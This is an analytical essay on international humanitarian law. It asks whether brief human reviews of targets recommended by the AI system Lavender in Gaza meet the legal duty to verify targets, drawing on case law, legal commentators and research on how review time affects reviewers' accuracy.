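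The US Department of Defense long denied that the presumption was customary law, though it prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". In July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual*, under which commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision brings American policy much closer to the Protocol but does not specify how strong the information must be.

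Schmitt and Schauss think the acceptable level of doubt depends on the value of the target. They express this as a formula:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the effect includes the chance that staff have identified the target correctly. Suppose that chance is 90 per cent, that the bomb would kill the person whether militant or civilian, and that killing a militant would certainly have the desired effect. The attack then passes the test if the benefit of killing a militant is more than one-ninth as great as the harm of killing a civilian. At 99 per cent certainty, the benefit need only be more than one ninety-ninth as great. Killing a low-level fighter may do little to the enemy's operations, and the smaller the benefit, the more certain the attacker would need to be.

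The authors warn against using the formula mechanically, and say that nobody can measure these values precisely. Taken on its own, the formula would also permit an attack on someone who was probably a civilian, if the target were valuable enough. At 10 per cent certainty that the person is a lawful target, the benefit would have to be more than nine times the harm, which a commander might well claim for the leader of an armed group.

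The legal philosopher Adil Haque would rule this out. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his position, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must always clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's value falls, because Haque thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one. Attacking a member of an armed group who does only minor administrative work might require near-certainty.

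Haque's minimum seems right to me as a reading of a rule that presumes people to be civilians, because the presumption would mean little if a 10 per cent probability that someone is not a civilian could override it.

The two approaches do agree that the less a target matters, the more certain the attacker has to be. The Israeli officers described the opposite, with careful checks for senior commanders and hardly any for junior militants.

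### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this idea in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary given the facts as they appeared to him.

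However, an attacker's belief must also be reasonable, not just honest. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. The rule against hindsight protects people from blame for facts they could not have known, but it gives much less protection to a reviewer who approves a recommendation without opening the file that contains evidence against it.

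### What does "feasible" mean?

One version of the ICRC's 1973 draft was stricter than the final rule and would have obliged planners to "ensure" that targets were military objectives. Another would have required "all reasonable steps". The conference settled on "everything feasible" after a long discussion of what that phrase meant.

When Britain signed the Protocol, it defined "feasible" broadly, as whatever was practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner writes that this seemed to let armies put their own interests ahead of civilians. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it changed its statement to include humanitarian considerations as well as military ones. A 1996 protocol on landmines contains much the same definition, which is now the usual one.

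The two parts of this wording can conflict. "Practically possible" suggests that an army that can check further must do so, while "taking military considerations into account" suggests that it may skip a check it is able to make if the check would put it at too great a military disadvantage.

Wolf takes the second view. He counts the civilians whom a precaution would save as its humanitarian benefit. Its military drawbacks might include delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or a lower chance of hitting the target. On his reading, a precaution is feasible when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. He adds that this comparison need not follow the same standard as proportionality, so an army can't skip a precaution merely by showing that the resulting civilian harm would not be excessive.

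Few other rules of war work like this. A state can't defend a deliberate attack on civilians by saying that obeying the prohibition would have been too burdensome. Wolf's reading explains why the drafters included military considerations, but it gives armies considerable discretion because they estimate both the burdens and the benefits themselves.

An army could also cite a staff shortage it created as a reason for short reviews. If it cuts its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20, long reviews become much harder to fit in. Quéguiner's discussion of precision weapons offers a partial answer. He concludes that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use the ones they own when this is practically possible. By analogy, an army might not have to hire more analysts, but it would have to assign its existing analysts to reviewing before it could call a longer review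 infeasible.

### One extra minute

Wolf's reading makes it possible to ask whether the law requires one more minute of review. On the humanitarian side, a simple estimate is:

extra civilians caught = recommendations × share who are civilians × extra share of them that reviewers catch

Suppose reviewers have 1,000 recommendations, and one more minute on each would let them catch an additional tenth of the civilians wrongly recommended as targets. The extra review would take 1,000 minutes, or about a working day for two people. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two people in ten with one that is wrong about one in a hundred. At those error rates, the extra review would catch 20 more civilians with the first system and one more with the second.

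| Civilians among 1,000 recommendations | Extra civilians caught | Extra review time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 1 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

In the first case, the minute would almost certainly be feasible in any planned campaign. Even in the second, two working days spread over a whole target list is little time to spend to save a life. The benefit could also be larger than the table shows, because an attack on a wrongly listed man at home may kill his family. It would be smaller if later checks would have caught the mistake anyway.

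The military disadvantage of a longer review depends on what limits the number of attacks. If a force has 1,000 approved targets and enough aircraft to strike 400 a day, a slower review need not delay any attacks. If reviewers are the bottleneck and currently spend one minute on each recommendation, doubling the time halves their output. If a rocket launcher is about to disappear into a tunnel, the extra minute may mean losing the chance to attack. More scrutiny can also lead reviewers to reject some targets who really are fighters, which Wolf counts as a disadvantage.

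The calculation fails if reviewers learn nothing from the extra minute, as with the male-voice check in Gaza. The feasible precaution is then a different check rather than more time on the same one. An army also needs to know its system's error rate before it can do this calculation, which is why Wolf regards measuring that rate as a precaution in itself.

### How careful have authorities said verification must be?

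The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is influential but not binding. It says commanders can't be expected to know every target personally, but they must ask for more information "even if there is only slight doubt", and order further reconnaissance if necessary. It also calls for a serious check of the information's accuracy, and says that interpreting "feasible" is a matter of common sense and good faith.

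This can be reconciled with the British standard of substantial doubt, because the two can apply at different moments. Slight doubt obliges the commander to look further if that is feasible, and substantial doubt that remains afterwards rules out the attack. On this reading, a reviewer who feels slightly unsure but approves anyway, despite having time to check, would breach the duty to verify even if the remaining doubt was too small to prohibit the attack.

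A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on the 1999 bombing campaign was more lenient. Paragraph 29 of the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* describes the duty to do everything feasible as high but not absolute. Commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. If precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate.

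An army with an accurate AI system might want to rely on that last point, but the committee gave no figure for "a very high percentage" and was advising a prosecutor on whether to open an investigation, not deciding a case. Quéguiner warns against reading the passage as an excuse for individual failures. Each incident still needs its own examination, and an attacker that repeatedly harms civilians has to change its precautions.

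Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard in December 2006, in a case about the targeted killing of suspected militants. The court treated these people as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Before attacking one, the army must have "most thoroughly verified" information about the person's identity and activity, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. If there is doubt, it must verify carefully before attacking. The army must also prefer arrest where feasible, avoid disproportionate harm to bystanders, and hold a thorough and independent investigation afterwards.

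The judgment binds the Israeli military directly, which makes it especially relevant to Gaza. How widely it applies is debatable, because the court was considering individually planned killings. Israel could also argue that members of Hamas's military wing are fighters, not civilians taking part in hostilities. That would change what the army has to prove about a person, but it would hardly reduce the need to establish that he is a member.

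The Kunduz case gives the most detailed account of how one commander checked a target. Early on 4 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base at Kunduz in Afghanistan, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked and that were stuck on a sandbank in a river. Infrared video showed many people around the tankers but not who they were. An informant said by telephone that they were all insurgents, and Klein had his staff contact him at least seven times to confirm that no civilians were present. The pilots suggested flying low over the crowd first to scatter it, but Klein refused. The bombs fell about forty minutes after the jets arrived and killed dozens of people, many of them civilians, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan.

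German prosecutors closed their investigation because Klein had believed that only insurgents were there. In a 2016 compensation case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found no breach of duty because the sources available to Klein had not revealed that civilians were present. Hanan lost at the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, but *Hanan v. Germany* concerned only whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly, not whether Klein's precautions were sufficient.

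The check failed even though it took forty minutes, 120 times as long as twenty seconds. All seven calls went to the same informant, so the later ones were unlikely to expose an error in the first. A low pass by the jets would have tested the informant's claim another way and might have given the people below a chance to run.

### Does a person have to make the judgement?

All of this assumes that a human does the verifying, which some lawyers say the law does not require. Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but not who or what must carry it out. If a machine could distinguish fighters from civilians better than people can, he sees no legal reason to insist on human judgement. He thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, not the best that humans can achieve. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control can be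 a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself".

The ICRC insists that people make these judgements themselves, arguing that legal duties fall on people, who can answer for their decisions. It considers relying solely on the output of one decision-support system unlikely to be enough. It also calls for sufficient time to deliberate but does not say how much.

States are divided on human control. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets. The United Kingdom also favours human control, but over a system's whole life, from design to use. In its view, direct human involvement in every detailed action is not always practical or desirable.

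The wording of Article 57 partly supports each side. The drafters in 1977 evidently meant people when they wrote "those who plan or decide". But the text does not specify how much of the analysis those people must do themselves, and commanders have long relied on radar, maps and other people's reports. Jensen himself accepts that commanders remain responsible for the systems they send into battle. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a person must judge each target, or may judge the system beforehand and then trust it with individual cases.

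Jensen wrote about autonomous weapons, but his argument also matters for decision-support systems. If he is right, a very short human check could be lawful when the software and the other checks verify targets well enough without it, and the army would have to prove that they do. If the ICRC is right, a person must still consider whether each particular target is lawful, however good the software is, and must have enough time and information to reach a conclusion that differs from the software's recommendation.

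## Can a twenty-second approval meet those requirements?

Most lawyers who criticise the twenty-second approvals do not call them illegal. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, writes that the reported practice would raise serious legal concerns even if it happened only occasionally, but concedes that it "remains unclear" how long a review must take. Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), call compliance with Article 57 "questionable". Their caution is sensible, because twenty seconds may be enough to review a strike on a rocket launcher in a field. Whether a twenty-second approval meets the requirements depends on what the reviewer had to find out and who else was checking.

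### The case against

The argument that the approvals broke the duty to verify targets has four premises:

1. Staff knew that about one recommendation in ten was wrong, so there was some doubt about every man on the list.
2. Further checks could have reduced that doubt.
3. Those checks were feasible.
4. Nobody made them.

If all four are true, the army did not do everything feasible.

Every source of intelligence is sometimes wrong, and armies may lawfully attack despite some uncertainty, so a 90 per cent chance that a man is a militant might be enough for an attack. The critics can accept this, because on the ICRC's reading even slight doubt obliges a commander to ask for more information, and a one in ten chance of error is more than slight. The 90 per cent figure is also an average. A man whose score was barely above the cut-off was presumably more likely to be a civilian than a man near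 the top of the scale, yet the officers described the same check for both.

Many of the known errors were of a kind that a person could catch with further checks. According to Andersin, the people Lavender reportedly mistook for militants included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and residents who shared a militant's name. An analyst who opened the file might tell two men with the same name apart in a few minutes. Facial recognition, which the Israeli military also used in Gaza, might have shown that a militant's brother was now carrying the militant's phone. Some lawyers think that a force with this technology must use it to confirm identity when it can. But cameras in crowded places often catch faces at bad angles, and one Israeli official said the technology had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Even a correct match identifies a man without showing whether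 he is a fighter.

The best evidence that longer checks were feasible may be the army's earlier practice. In 2023, before the war, an Israeli official said that work on one target had fallen from hours to minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". The army's lawyers could fairly reply that feasibility depends on the circumstances, which changed completely on 7 October. But a hundred people could have given three minutes to every name on Lavender's list in less than a day.

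Dorsey and Bo also make a case that doesn't depend on the error rate. In a 2024 post, they argue that staff, with or without AI, cannot take the required precautions unless they have time to "delve deep into the target" (summarised in Klaudia Klonowska, *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza*, Articles of War, 2024). This claim is broader and harder to defend, because a reviewer may not need to delve into a target that colleagues have already examined thoroughly.

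The remaining premise, that nobody made the further checks, is the hardest for an outsider to prove, and most of the replies concern it.

### The replies

Michael Schmitt, a West Point law professor who co-wrote the formula for uncertain attacks described earlier, gives the main reply in Articles of War's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He thinks criticism of the twenty seconds takes them out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is "but one step" in a longer process. As he summarises the Israeli military's account, a more senior intelligence officer vets the analyst's conclusion, and a planning cell that includes legal advisers then decides whether and how to attack.

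Two Israeli academics, Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran, defend the process in a similar way. According to Klonowska, they say the precautions are taken in a separate examination by operational, legal and intelligence authorities. Mimran adds that the lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target and send it back. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* prints a fuller quotation from the officer who gave the twenty-second figure. In it, he says he spent that long on each target "at this stage", which implies that there were other stages. But he also said he had "zero added-value as a human".

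The legal point is sound, since commanders may rely on checks that other people have made. But it is an adequate reply to the officers only if the later steps took place and tested the claim that the man was a militant. Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the military used these tools and is discussing them in the abstract. He calls reports that some staff accepted whatever the systems produced "especially troubling". According to Klonowska, Mimran has said elsewhere that people under pressure are more likely to accept a recommendation.

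Schmitt and the officers also describe different starting points for the work. In Schmitt's example, the army intercepts a call about a future rocket attack, made from a suspected Hamas operative's phone. An analyst then asks Lavender for everything the military has on that person. The suspicion precedes the search and comes from evidence that an analyst could explain. In the officers' account, Lavender supplied the name and the analyst had no suspicion of his own. Twenty seconds with the software could be reasonable in Schmitt's example, because the analyst is adding to an existing case.

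Another reply is that software with a brief human check may make fewer mistakes than people working alone. Human analysts overlook reports, use old information and get tired. Schmitt considers it arguable that failing to use such tools could sometimes violate the duty to take precautions. He adds that people in combat often trust their own instincts over a machine's output, which can also endanger civilians.

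Lavender may well have been more accurate than Israel's analysts were before it, but nobody has published their error rate to compare with its 10 per cent. A lower error rate can also produce far more mistakes if the list is longer. Analysts working alone who were wrong about 20 per cent of fifty people would list ten civilians, while software that is wrong about 10 per cent of 37,000 people lists 3,700. The longer list also contains 33,300 militants, and the law sets no limit on how many lawful targets an army may attack, so the number of mistakes does not prove a breach by itself.

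However, Article 57 requires the army to do everything feasible, not just to improve on its old method. If checking Lavender's recommendations for five minutes would spare more civilians than checking them for twenty seconds, and the army has time for the longer check, it has to do it, no matter how error-prone its analysts used to be. Schmitt himself says that one benefit of these tools is that they free up time to assess each person more thoroughly. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval said that the method "saved a lot of time", but by his account the army did not use that time to assess the people he was reviewing.

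### Can both sides be describing the same process?

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher who wrote about the conflicting accounts in Opinio Juris, thinks both can be true because one describes the rules and the other describes the practice. He points out that the military did not explicitly deny the twenty-second review.

If Elliott is right, neither account settles the legal question. A written procedure is not evidence of compliance if staff did not follow it, and an officer who knows how little he did himself may not know what his colleagues did.

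Elliott tries to test the later steps against the pace of the bombing. The Israeli air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran said an estimate of at most 50 lawyers, working rotating shifts, was "close" for the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott guesses that about ten were available for targeting at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott thinks diligent review at that pace is implausible, especially in a country in shock.

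Seventeen minutes is about fifty times as long as twenty seconds. It might be enough to apply the law to a file whose facts are settled, but it would rarely be enough to check the facts. The seventeen-minute estimate is rough because the number of lawyers on duty is a guess and staff had probably prepared some of the targets before the war.

In a comment on the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that a lawyer's review of every target is good practice but not always possible, particularly in large-scale combat, so missing reviews don't prove that an army is careless. But Cox's experience is a good reason to want these reviews. Cox reported taking part in thousands of them and, on several occasions, raising concerns that averted a strike that would undoubtedly have killed civilians.

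Elliott's explanation fits the evidence about the early weeks better than either side's account alone, though nobody outside the military can confirm it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the tools seem to have been used more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Outsiders can still work out which legal conclusion would follow from each version of the facts.

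### Twenty seconds as the only human check

Suppose Lavender recommends 1,000 men, 100 of whom are civilians, and one officer spends twenty seconds on each, confirming that the target is male. The officer catches none of the 100 civilians, because they are all men. If nobody else checks whether the men are militants, the army breaches its duty to verify, at least for attacks it could plan in advance.

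Jensen's view that a machine may do the verifying wouldn't help the army here. If an analyst with a few more minutes would have found some of the 100, relying on the software was not doing everything feasible. Any defence would therefore have to be that the army couldn't spare those minutes.

Wolf does let armies consider the burden of better checks, but he sets a limit. If a method produces an extremely high rate of false positives and reviewers don't correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful however burdensome a better check would be. He gives no figure for "extremely high", and it would be difficult to argue that a rate of one in ten qualifies.

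The conclusion would be different if the target were visibly military. An officer who watches live video of a rocket launcher for twenty seconds may be able to verify the target alone, because the video shows what it is.

### Twenty seconds after several independent checks

Now suppose that two other people, using different evidence, have examined each man before the final officer sees the file, and that each catches 70 per cent of the civilians still on the list. The first leaves 30 of the 100 civilians on the list and the second leaves nine. The final officer needs only to confirm that both checks took place and that nothing has changed, which could take twenty seconds. This would probably be lawful, unless the army had an easy way to find the remaining nine.

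The result depends heavily on the checks being independent. If the second person reads only a summary written by the first, the second check may miss all 30 civilians still on the list. The Washington Post reported that senior commanders could not see which findings came from an algorithm, which gives some reason to doubt that the Israeli checks were independent.

Articles of War's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) describes Fire Factory, another Israeli AI tool, as combining target development with capabilities analysis, roughly the stage at which staff choose a weapon. Elliott also fears that this removes the separation between the people who identify targets and the people who strike them. Cox replied that the two groups work closely together for good reason, and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. But colleagues can check each other's work in the same room as long as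 they look at different evidence. If they all rely on the same score, putting them in separate buildings doesn't provide that check.

Some later checks can't detect that a civilian has been listed as a target by mistake. Staff who estimate civilian harm count the neighbours and relatives a bomb might kill, but they count the listed man's death as a military gain, even if he is a civilian. A careful proportionality assessment therefore doesn't make up for weak verification. Dorsey (2025) similarly argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that an attacker must exhaust its precautions before and while it weighs harm against advantage.

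In the Israeli military's account, the analyst's check comes near the beginning of the process. The order doesn't change the arithmetic, provided that later reviewers know how little the analyst checked. If they assume the analyst has studied the man's file, the approval may do more harm than good, because they will look less carefully at a name that nobody has really examined.

### Twenty seconds to update a location

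In the last version, staff have already established that a man is a fighter, and they use the twenty seconds only to confirm where he is. Most of the legal criticism then does not apply, because nobody is deciding his status in that time.

A twenty-second approval could well be lawful, but only if the earlier verification was thorough and recent enough to rely on, and twenty seconds is enough to answer the question about location. If a drone has followed a truck since it left a weapons store, an operator can confirm in seconds that it is still the same truck. An alert that a man has come home is weaker evidence, because it may show only that his phone is there. Wolf says the relevant measure for such tracking software is how often it reports that someone is home when he isn't, and nobody has published that rate.

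The operator may also learn something that changes the decision, for example that relatives have arrived for the evening. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack would then apply, and someone would need time to re-estimate the civilian harm.

B.'s account doesn't fit this version. He was deciding whether to accept people Lavender had just marked, and tracking them to their homes was a separate step with its own software. The check he describes was either the only real check of a man's status or one of several, depending on what the later reviewers did. Reports that the male check was the only one relied on in the early weeks suggest that at least some attacks in that period had no other check.

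### Time pressure that the attacker creates

The army could still argue that there was no time for a longer review. The strength of this argument depends on where the time pressure came from. Schmitt writes that staff can verify some targets very quickly, such as a rocket launcher, while verifying a person who may be taking part in hostilities but isn't currently fighting takes "far greater effort". The men B. reviewed were in the second group.

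| | Rocket launcher about to move | Alleged junior militant at home |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can see | The launcher itself | A house, and an alert that he has entered it |
| When they could have checked | In the few minutes since it appeared | At any time since his name went on the list |
| Likely cost of a ten-minute delay | It fires or disappears | He may go out, but will probably come home again |
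| Civilians nearby | Depends on the site | Very likely his family |

Staff had little reason to rush the second case. They could have reviewed the man's status days before the alert, and tracking people to their homes works only because they keep returning there. Wiese and Langer note that, according to officers, there was also sometimes a substantial gap between the alert and the bombing, which staff could have used to check again.

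The reviewer also has to decide whether the man at home may lawfully be attacked. Wiese and Langer argue that if Hamas members don't count as combatants, Israel may attack them only while they are actively engaged in hostilities, which a sleeping man is not. The ICRC's 2009 guidance is less restrictive and allows attacks at any time on members of an armed group whose continuous function is to fight. Even under that guidance, the reviewer has to know what the man does for Hamas, and confirming that his voice is male doesn't establish that.

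Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, turns this difference into a general argument. It accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but adds that the word is "not infinitely elastic". If an army chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time to verify targets, it can't use the shortage of time as an excuse. Similarly, under the general rules on state responsibility, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. This is only an analogy, since feasibility is part of the duty itself and not an excuse for breaking it.

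The best answer to Human Rights Watch is that attackers nearly always choose their own tempo. A general who orders an offensive for dawn leaves the staff one night to check the targets, and the law has never required generals to postpone an offensive until the staff have had as much time as they would like. Speed may bring a real advantage, for instance if an army can strike members of an armed group before they disappear into tunnels. Wolf includes slower operations among the military disadvantages that an army may weigh. If time pressure that the attacker created never counted, the military considerations in "feasible" would include little except delays that the enemy caused.

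Some defenders of Israel go much further. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* says that a force must take a precaution only when this will not compromise the expected military advantage. Its example is a warning that would alert the enemy's air defences, which would greatly reduce that advantage. Applied literally, though, the rule would excuse an army from any precaution that reduced its advantage even slightly, and the humanitarian half of the definition would have no effect.

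Human Rights Watch is right that an attacker can't treat its own timetable as something outside its control. But speed can be a military benefit, as the opposing side argues, so a flat rule against counting self-imposed pressure goes too far. It makes more sense to apply the test earlier, when commanders decide how fast to attack and how many reviewers to assign, because they have to take feasible precautions in those decisions too. That means asking what they would have given up by allowing more time and how many civilians that time would have saved.

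Delaying the dawn offensive might lose the advantage of surprise and get soldiers killed. Delaying strikes on the junior militants in Gaza would apparently have done little harm, since one officer said they weren't worth the manpower. Elliott adds that on 8 October Israel had no troops in Gaza to protect. The main threat was rockets, and he finds it hard to believe that all 3,600 early targets were active launch sites. In this case, Human Rights Watch's rule and Wolf's weighing of harms lead to the same conclusion. Their conclusions would differ if the army had to strike a large number of fighters before they dispersed and had not been able to review the list beforehand.

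### Breach by a state, crime by a person

A state can breach the duty to verify even if no one wanted to harm civilians. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Wiese and Langer note that a party owes compensation if it violates the law of armed conflict. Schmitt reminds Israel that this responsibility applies even when soldiers exceed their authority. So if the directives required a full examination of every target and analysts ignored them, Israel would still be responsible. The directives might help a senior officer accused personally, but they wouldn't help the state much.

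Convicting a person is much harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court does not list failure to verify a target as a war crime in itself, so a prosecutor would have to prove a crime such as intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that recklessness could be enough for attacks on civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether anything less is enough. The damage alone does not prove a crime either. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, writes that rockets that destroy civilian housing do not always amount to an indiscriminate attack, "let alone a war crime".

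An officer who believed that each man was probably a militant did not, on that belief, intend to kill a civilian. The difficulty is that the same officer could be almost certain that some of the men were civilians. If each recommendation has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a batch of sixty contains no mistakes is:

0.9^60 ≈ 0.002, or about one in 500

The commanders who approved the method for tens of thousands of people could be even surer that some attacks would be mistakes. Anyone who orders thousands of attacks by any method knows this, so knowing it isn't the same as intending to kill civilians. Recklessness is a more plausible charge, and it would depend on whether the commanders knew the risk and turned down an easy way to reduce it. Articles of War's *Algorithms of War* (2024) similarly accepts that uncertain intelligence leads to honest mistakes,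 but says that some decisions are better understood as "grossly reckless or intentional conduct".

Review time would be useful evidence in such a case, but mostly about the people who set it. One short review proves little, since the officer may have studied the file the day before. Thousands of equally short reviews by many officers would be hard to explain as individual laziness and would suggest an instruction or a tolerated routine. Wiese and Langer think commanders may have committed a breach by giving sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without further review.

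A short review could even help a reviewer's defence. An officer who reviewed a man for twenty seconds probably never learned that he was a civilian. One who spent an hour, discovered that the phone belonged to the man's brother and approved the attack anyway would be in far worse trouble. But the law can't excuse ignorance too readily, or every army would have a reason to keep its reviewers uninformed. Andersin quotes the Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven, who wrote that a commander must not "turn a blind eye on the facts of the situation". Timestamps alone wouldn't prove that an officer had done so. A prosecutor would also want to know which files the officer could open, what superiors had said about the error rate, and what happened to officers who rejected too many names.

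The most important document might be the record of the sample check done two weeks into the war. It would show that the army had measured the error rate, who saw the result, and whether anyone proposed a longer review before the commanders let officers adopt the lists.

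## How does review time affect the errors a person catches?

Requiring a longer review is worthwhile only if the extra time helps reviewers catch more false positives. Psychologists have studied how time affects accuracy for more than a century, mostly using decisions far simpler than whether a man belongs to an armed group. Their work suggests that extra time doesn't improve accuracy at first, then improves it a lot, then adds very little. The length of each phase depends on the task, and none of the experiments described here measured it using real target files.

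### The speed–accuracy curve

In 1911 the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Their accuracy varied in an orderly way with how long they took to answer. Researchers have since found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*).

The leading explanation is that people gather evidence in small pieces and decide once it favors one option strongly enough. For example, a factory inspector checking whether a batch has too many defects might look at only three items and happen to pick unusually good ones. Checking thirty items makes luck matter much less, but takes ten times as long. People can decide faster by settling for weaker evidence, but they make more mistakes.

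To measure the trade-off, researchers often show people something and make them wait for a tone before they answer. By varying the delay, the researchers control how long people have to think. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* attributes the equation that usually describes the results to Wickelgren:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t−δ))) when t is greater than δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that

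| Symbol | General meaning | Meaning in a review |
|---|---|---|
| t | Time before the person answers | Review time |
| d′ ("d-prime") | How well the person tells two kinds of case apart | How well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from correct ones |
| δ (delta) | The moment at which accuracy first rises above chance | Time needed to open the file and find the first useful evidence |
| β (beta) | How quickly accuracy then approaches its ceiling | How quickly the reviewer gets through the useful evidence |
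| λ (lambda) | The ceiling | The best this reviewer could do with this file, given unlimited time |

Researchers use d′ to measure how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from correct ones. They calculate it from the share of each that the reviewer rejects. They include both because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 20 per cent of the correct ones has a d′ of about 1.7. A reviewer who rejects half of each has a d′ of zero, because the decisions are unrelated to whether the recommendations are correct.

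*Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* notes that d′ reaches about 63 per cent of its ceiling at time δ + 1/β. It reaches 86 per cent after another period of 1/β and 95 per cent after a third. Each period closes the same share of the remaining gap, so each raises d′ by less than the one before.

The laboratory figures for β and δ can't be used for targeting because the laboratory tasks are so short. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fits a similar curve to decisions that took between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds, and Heitz has used deadlines of under a second. Even the shape of the curve is an assumption when a review lasts minutes. An analyst might learn nothing from a file for four minutes and then find the phone record that settles the matter. Such jumps would probably look more like a smooth curve when averaged over many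 files, though.

In these terms, the male-voice check in Gaza had a ceiling of zero for telling civilian men from militant men.

The effect of review time on the errors caught will differ between reviewers. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload can use up. They expect a veteran commander to judge some situations soundly in little time, while a novice needs much more effort. Their argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but it suggests that the same analyst might need longer for the sixtieth file of the day than for the first.

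### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that after t seconds (for t above 10) a reviewer's chance of catching an error is:

0.8 × (1 − e^(−(t−10)/300))

This has the same shape as the standard curve but gives a probability (Wolf's detection rate) instead of d′. The reviewer catches no errors in the first 10 seconds and can never catch more than 80 per cent of them.

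| Review time | Errors caught | Errors passed | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3 | 97 | 5.6 |
| 1 minute | 12 | 88 | 17 |
| 3 minutes | 35 | 65 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 69 | 31 | 167 |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 20 | 500 |

Lengthening each review from 20 seconds to 10 minutes takes 161 more hours and catches 66 more errors, or about two and a half hours per error. Going from 10 minutes to 30 takes another 333 hours and catches only 11 more, or about 30 hours per error. Avoiding the bombing of a civilian's home may still be worth 30 hours of an analyst's time, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that 10 minutes is enough. But the army has reason to ask whether analysts could save more people by using those hours differently.

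The last 20 errors remain because the files lack the information needed to detect them. If a file shows what a militant's phone has been doing but not who is carrying it, rereading won't reveal that the militant gave it to his brother. Somebody has to add new evidence, which raises the ceiling on the share of errors a reviewer can catch. If better files raised that ceiling from 80 to 95 per cent, a ten-minute review would miss 18 errors, fewer than a thirty-minute review of the old files.

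An army's average review time can also be misleading if it is reported alone. Suppose reviewers spend 20 seconds on half the recommendations and 19 minutes 40 seconds on the rest. Their average is ten minutes, but they miss almost 60 errors, compared with 31 if every review took ten minutes. They catch far fewer errors with the extra time on the long reviews than they would have caught by spending it on the short ones.

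The table also leaves out what happens to the 900 correct recommendations. A reviewer who looks harder may doubt some of them too. If ten-minute reviewers wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct recommendations, they would lose 90 lawful targets while catching 69 errors, and would make the right decision in 879 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers who spent 20 seconds on each recommendation and rejected no correct ones would be right in 903.

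That measure counts all mistakes equally and rates the person who approves almost everything as the better reviewer. Staff can reconsider a militant they wrongly rejected as a target, but a civilian they wrongly approved may already be dead. An army that wants to know what its reviews achieve has to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

### Does more time help people reject bad advice?

The curve describes people working alone, but a reviewer starts with a machine's answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps people reject such an answer when it is wrong. They recruited 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, the workers judged 36 more with an AI prediction shown, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for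 each.

In eight of these cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. The workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10 per cent of the time whatever the time limit, so the extra time didn't make them more likely to disagree in general.

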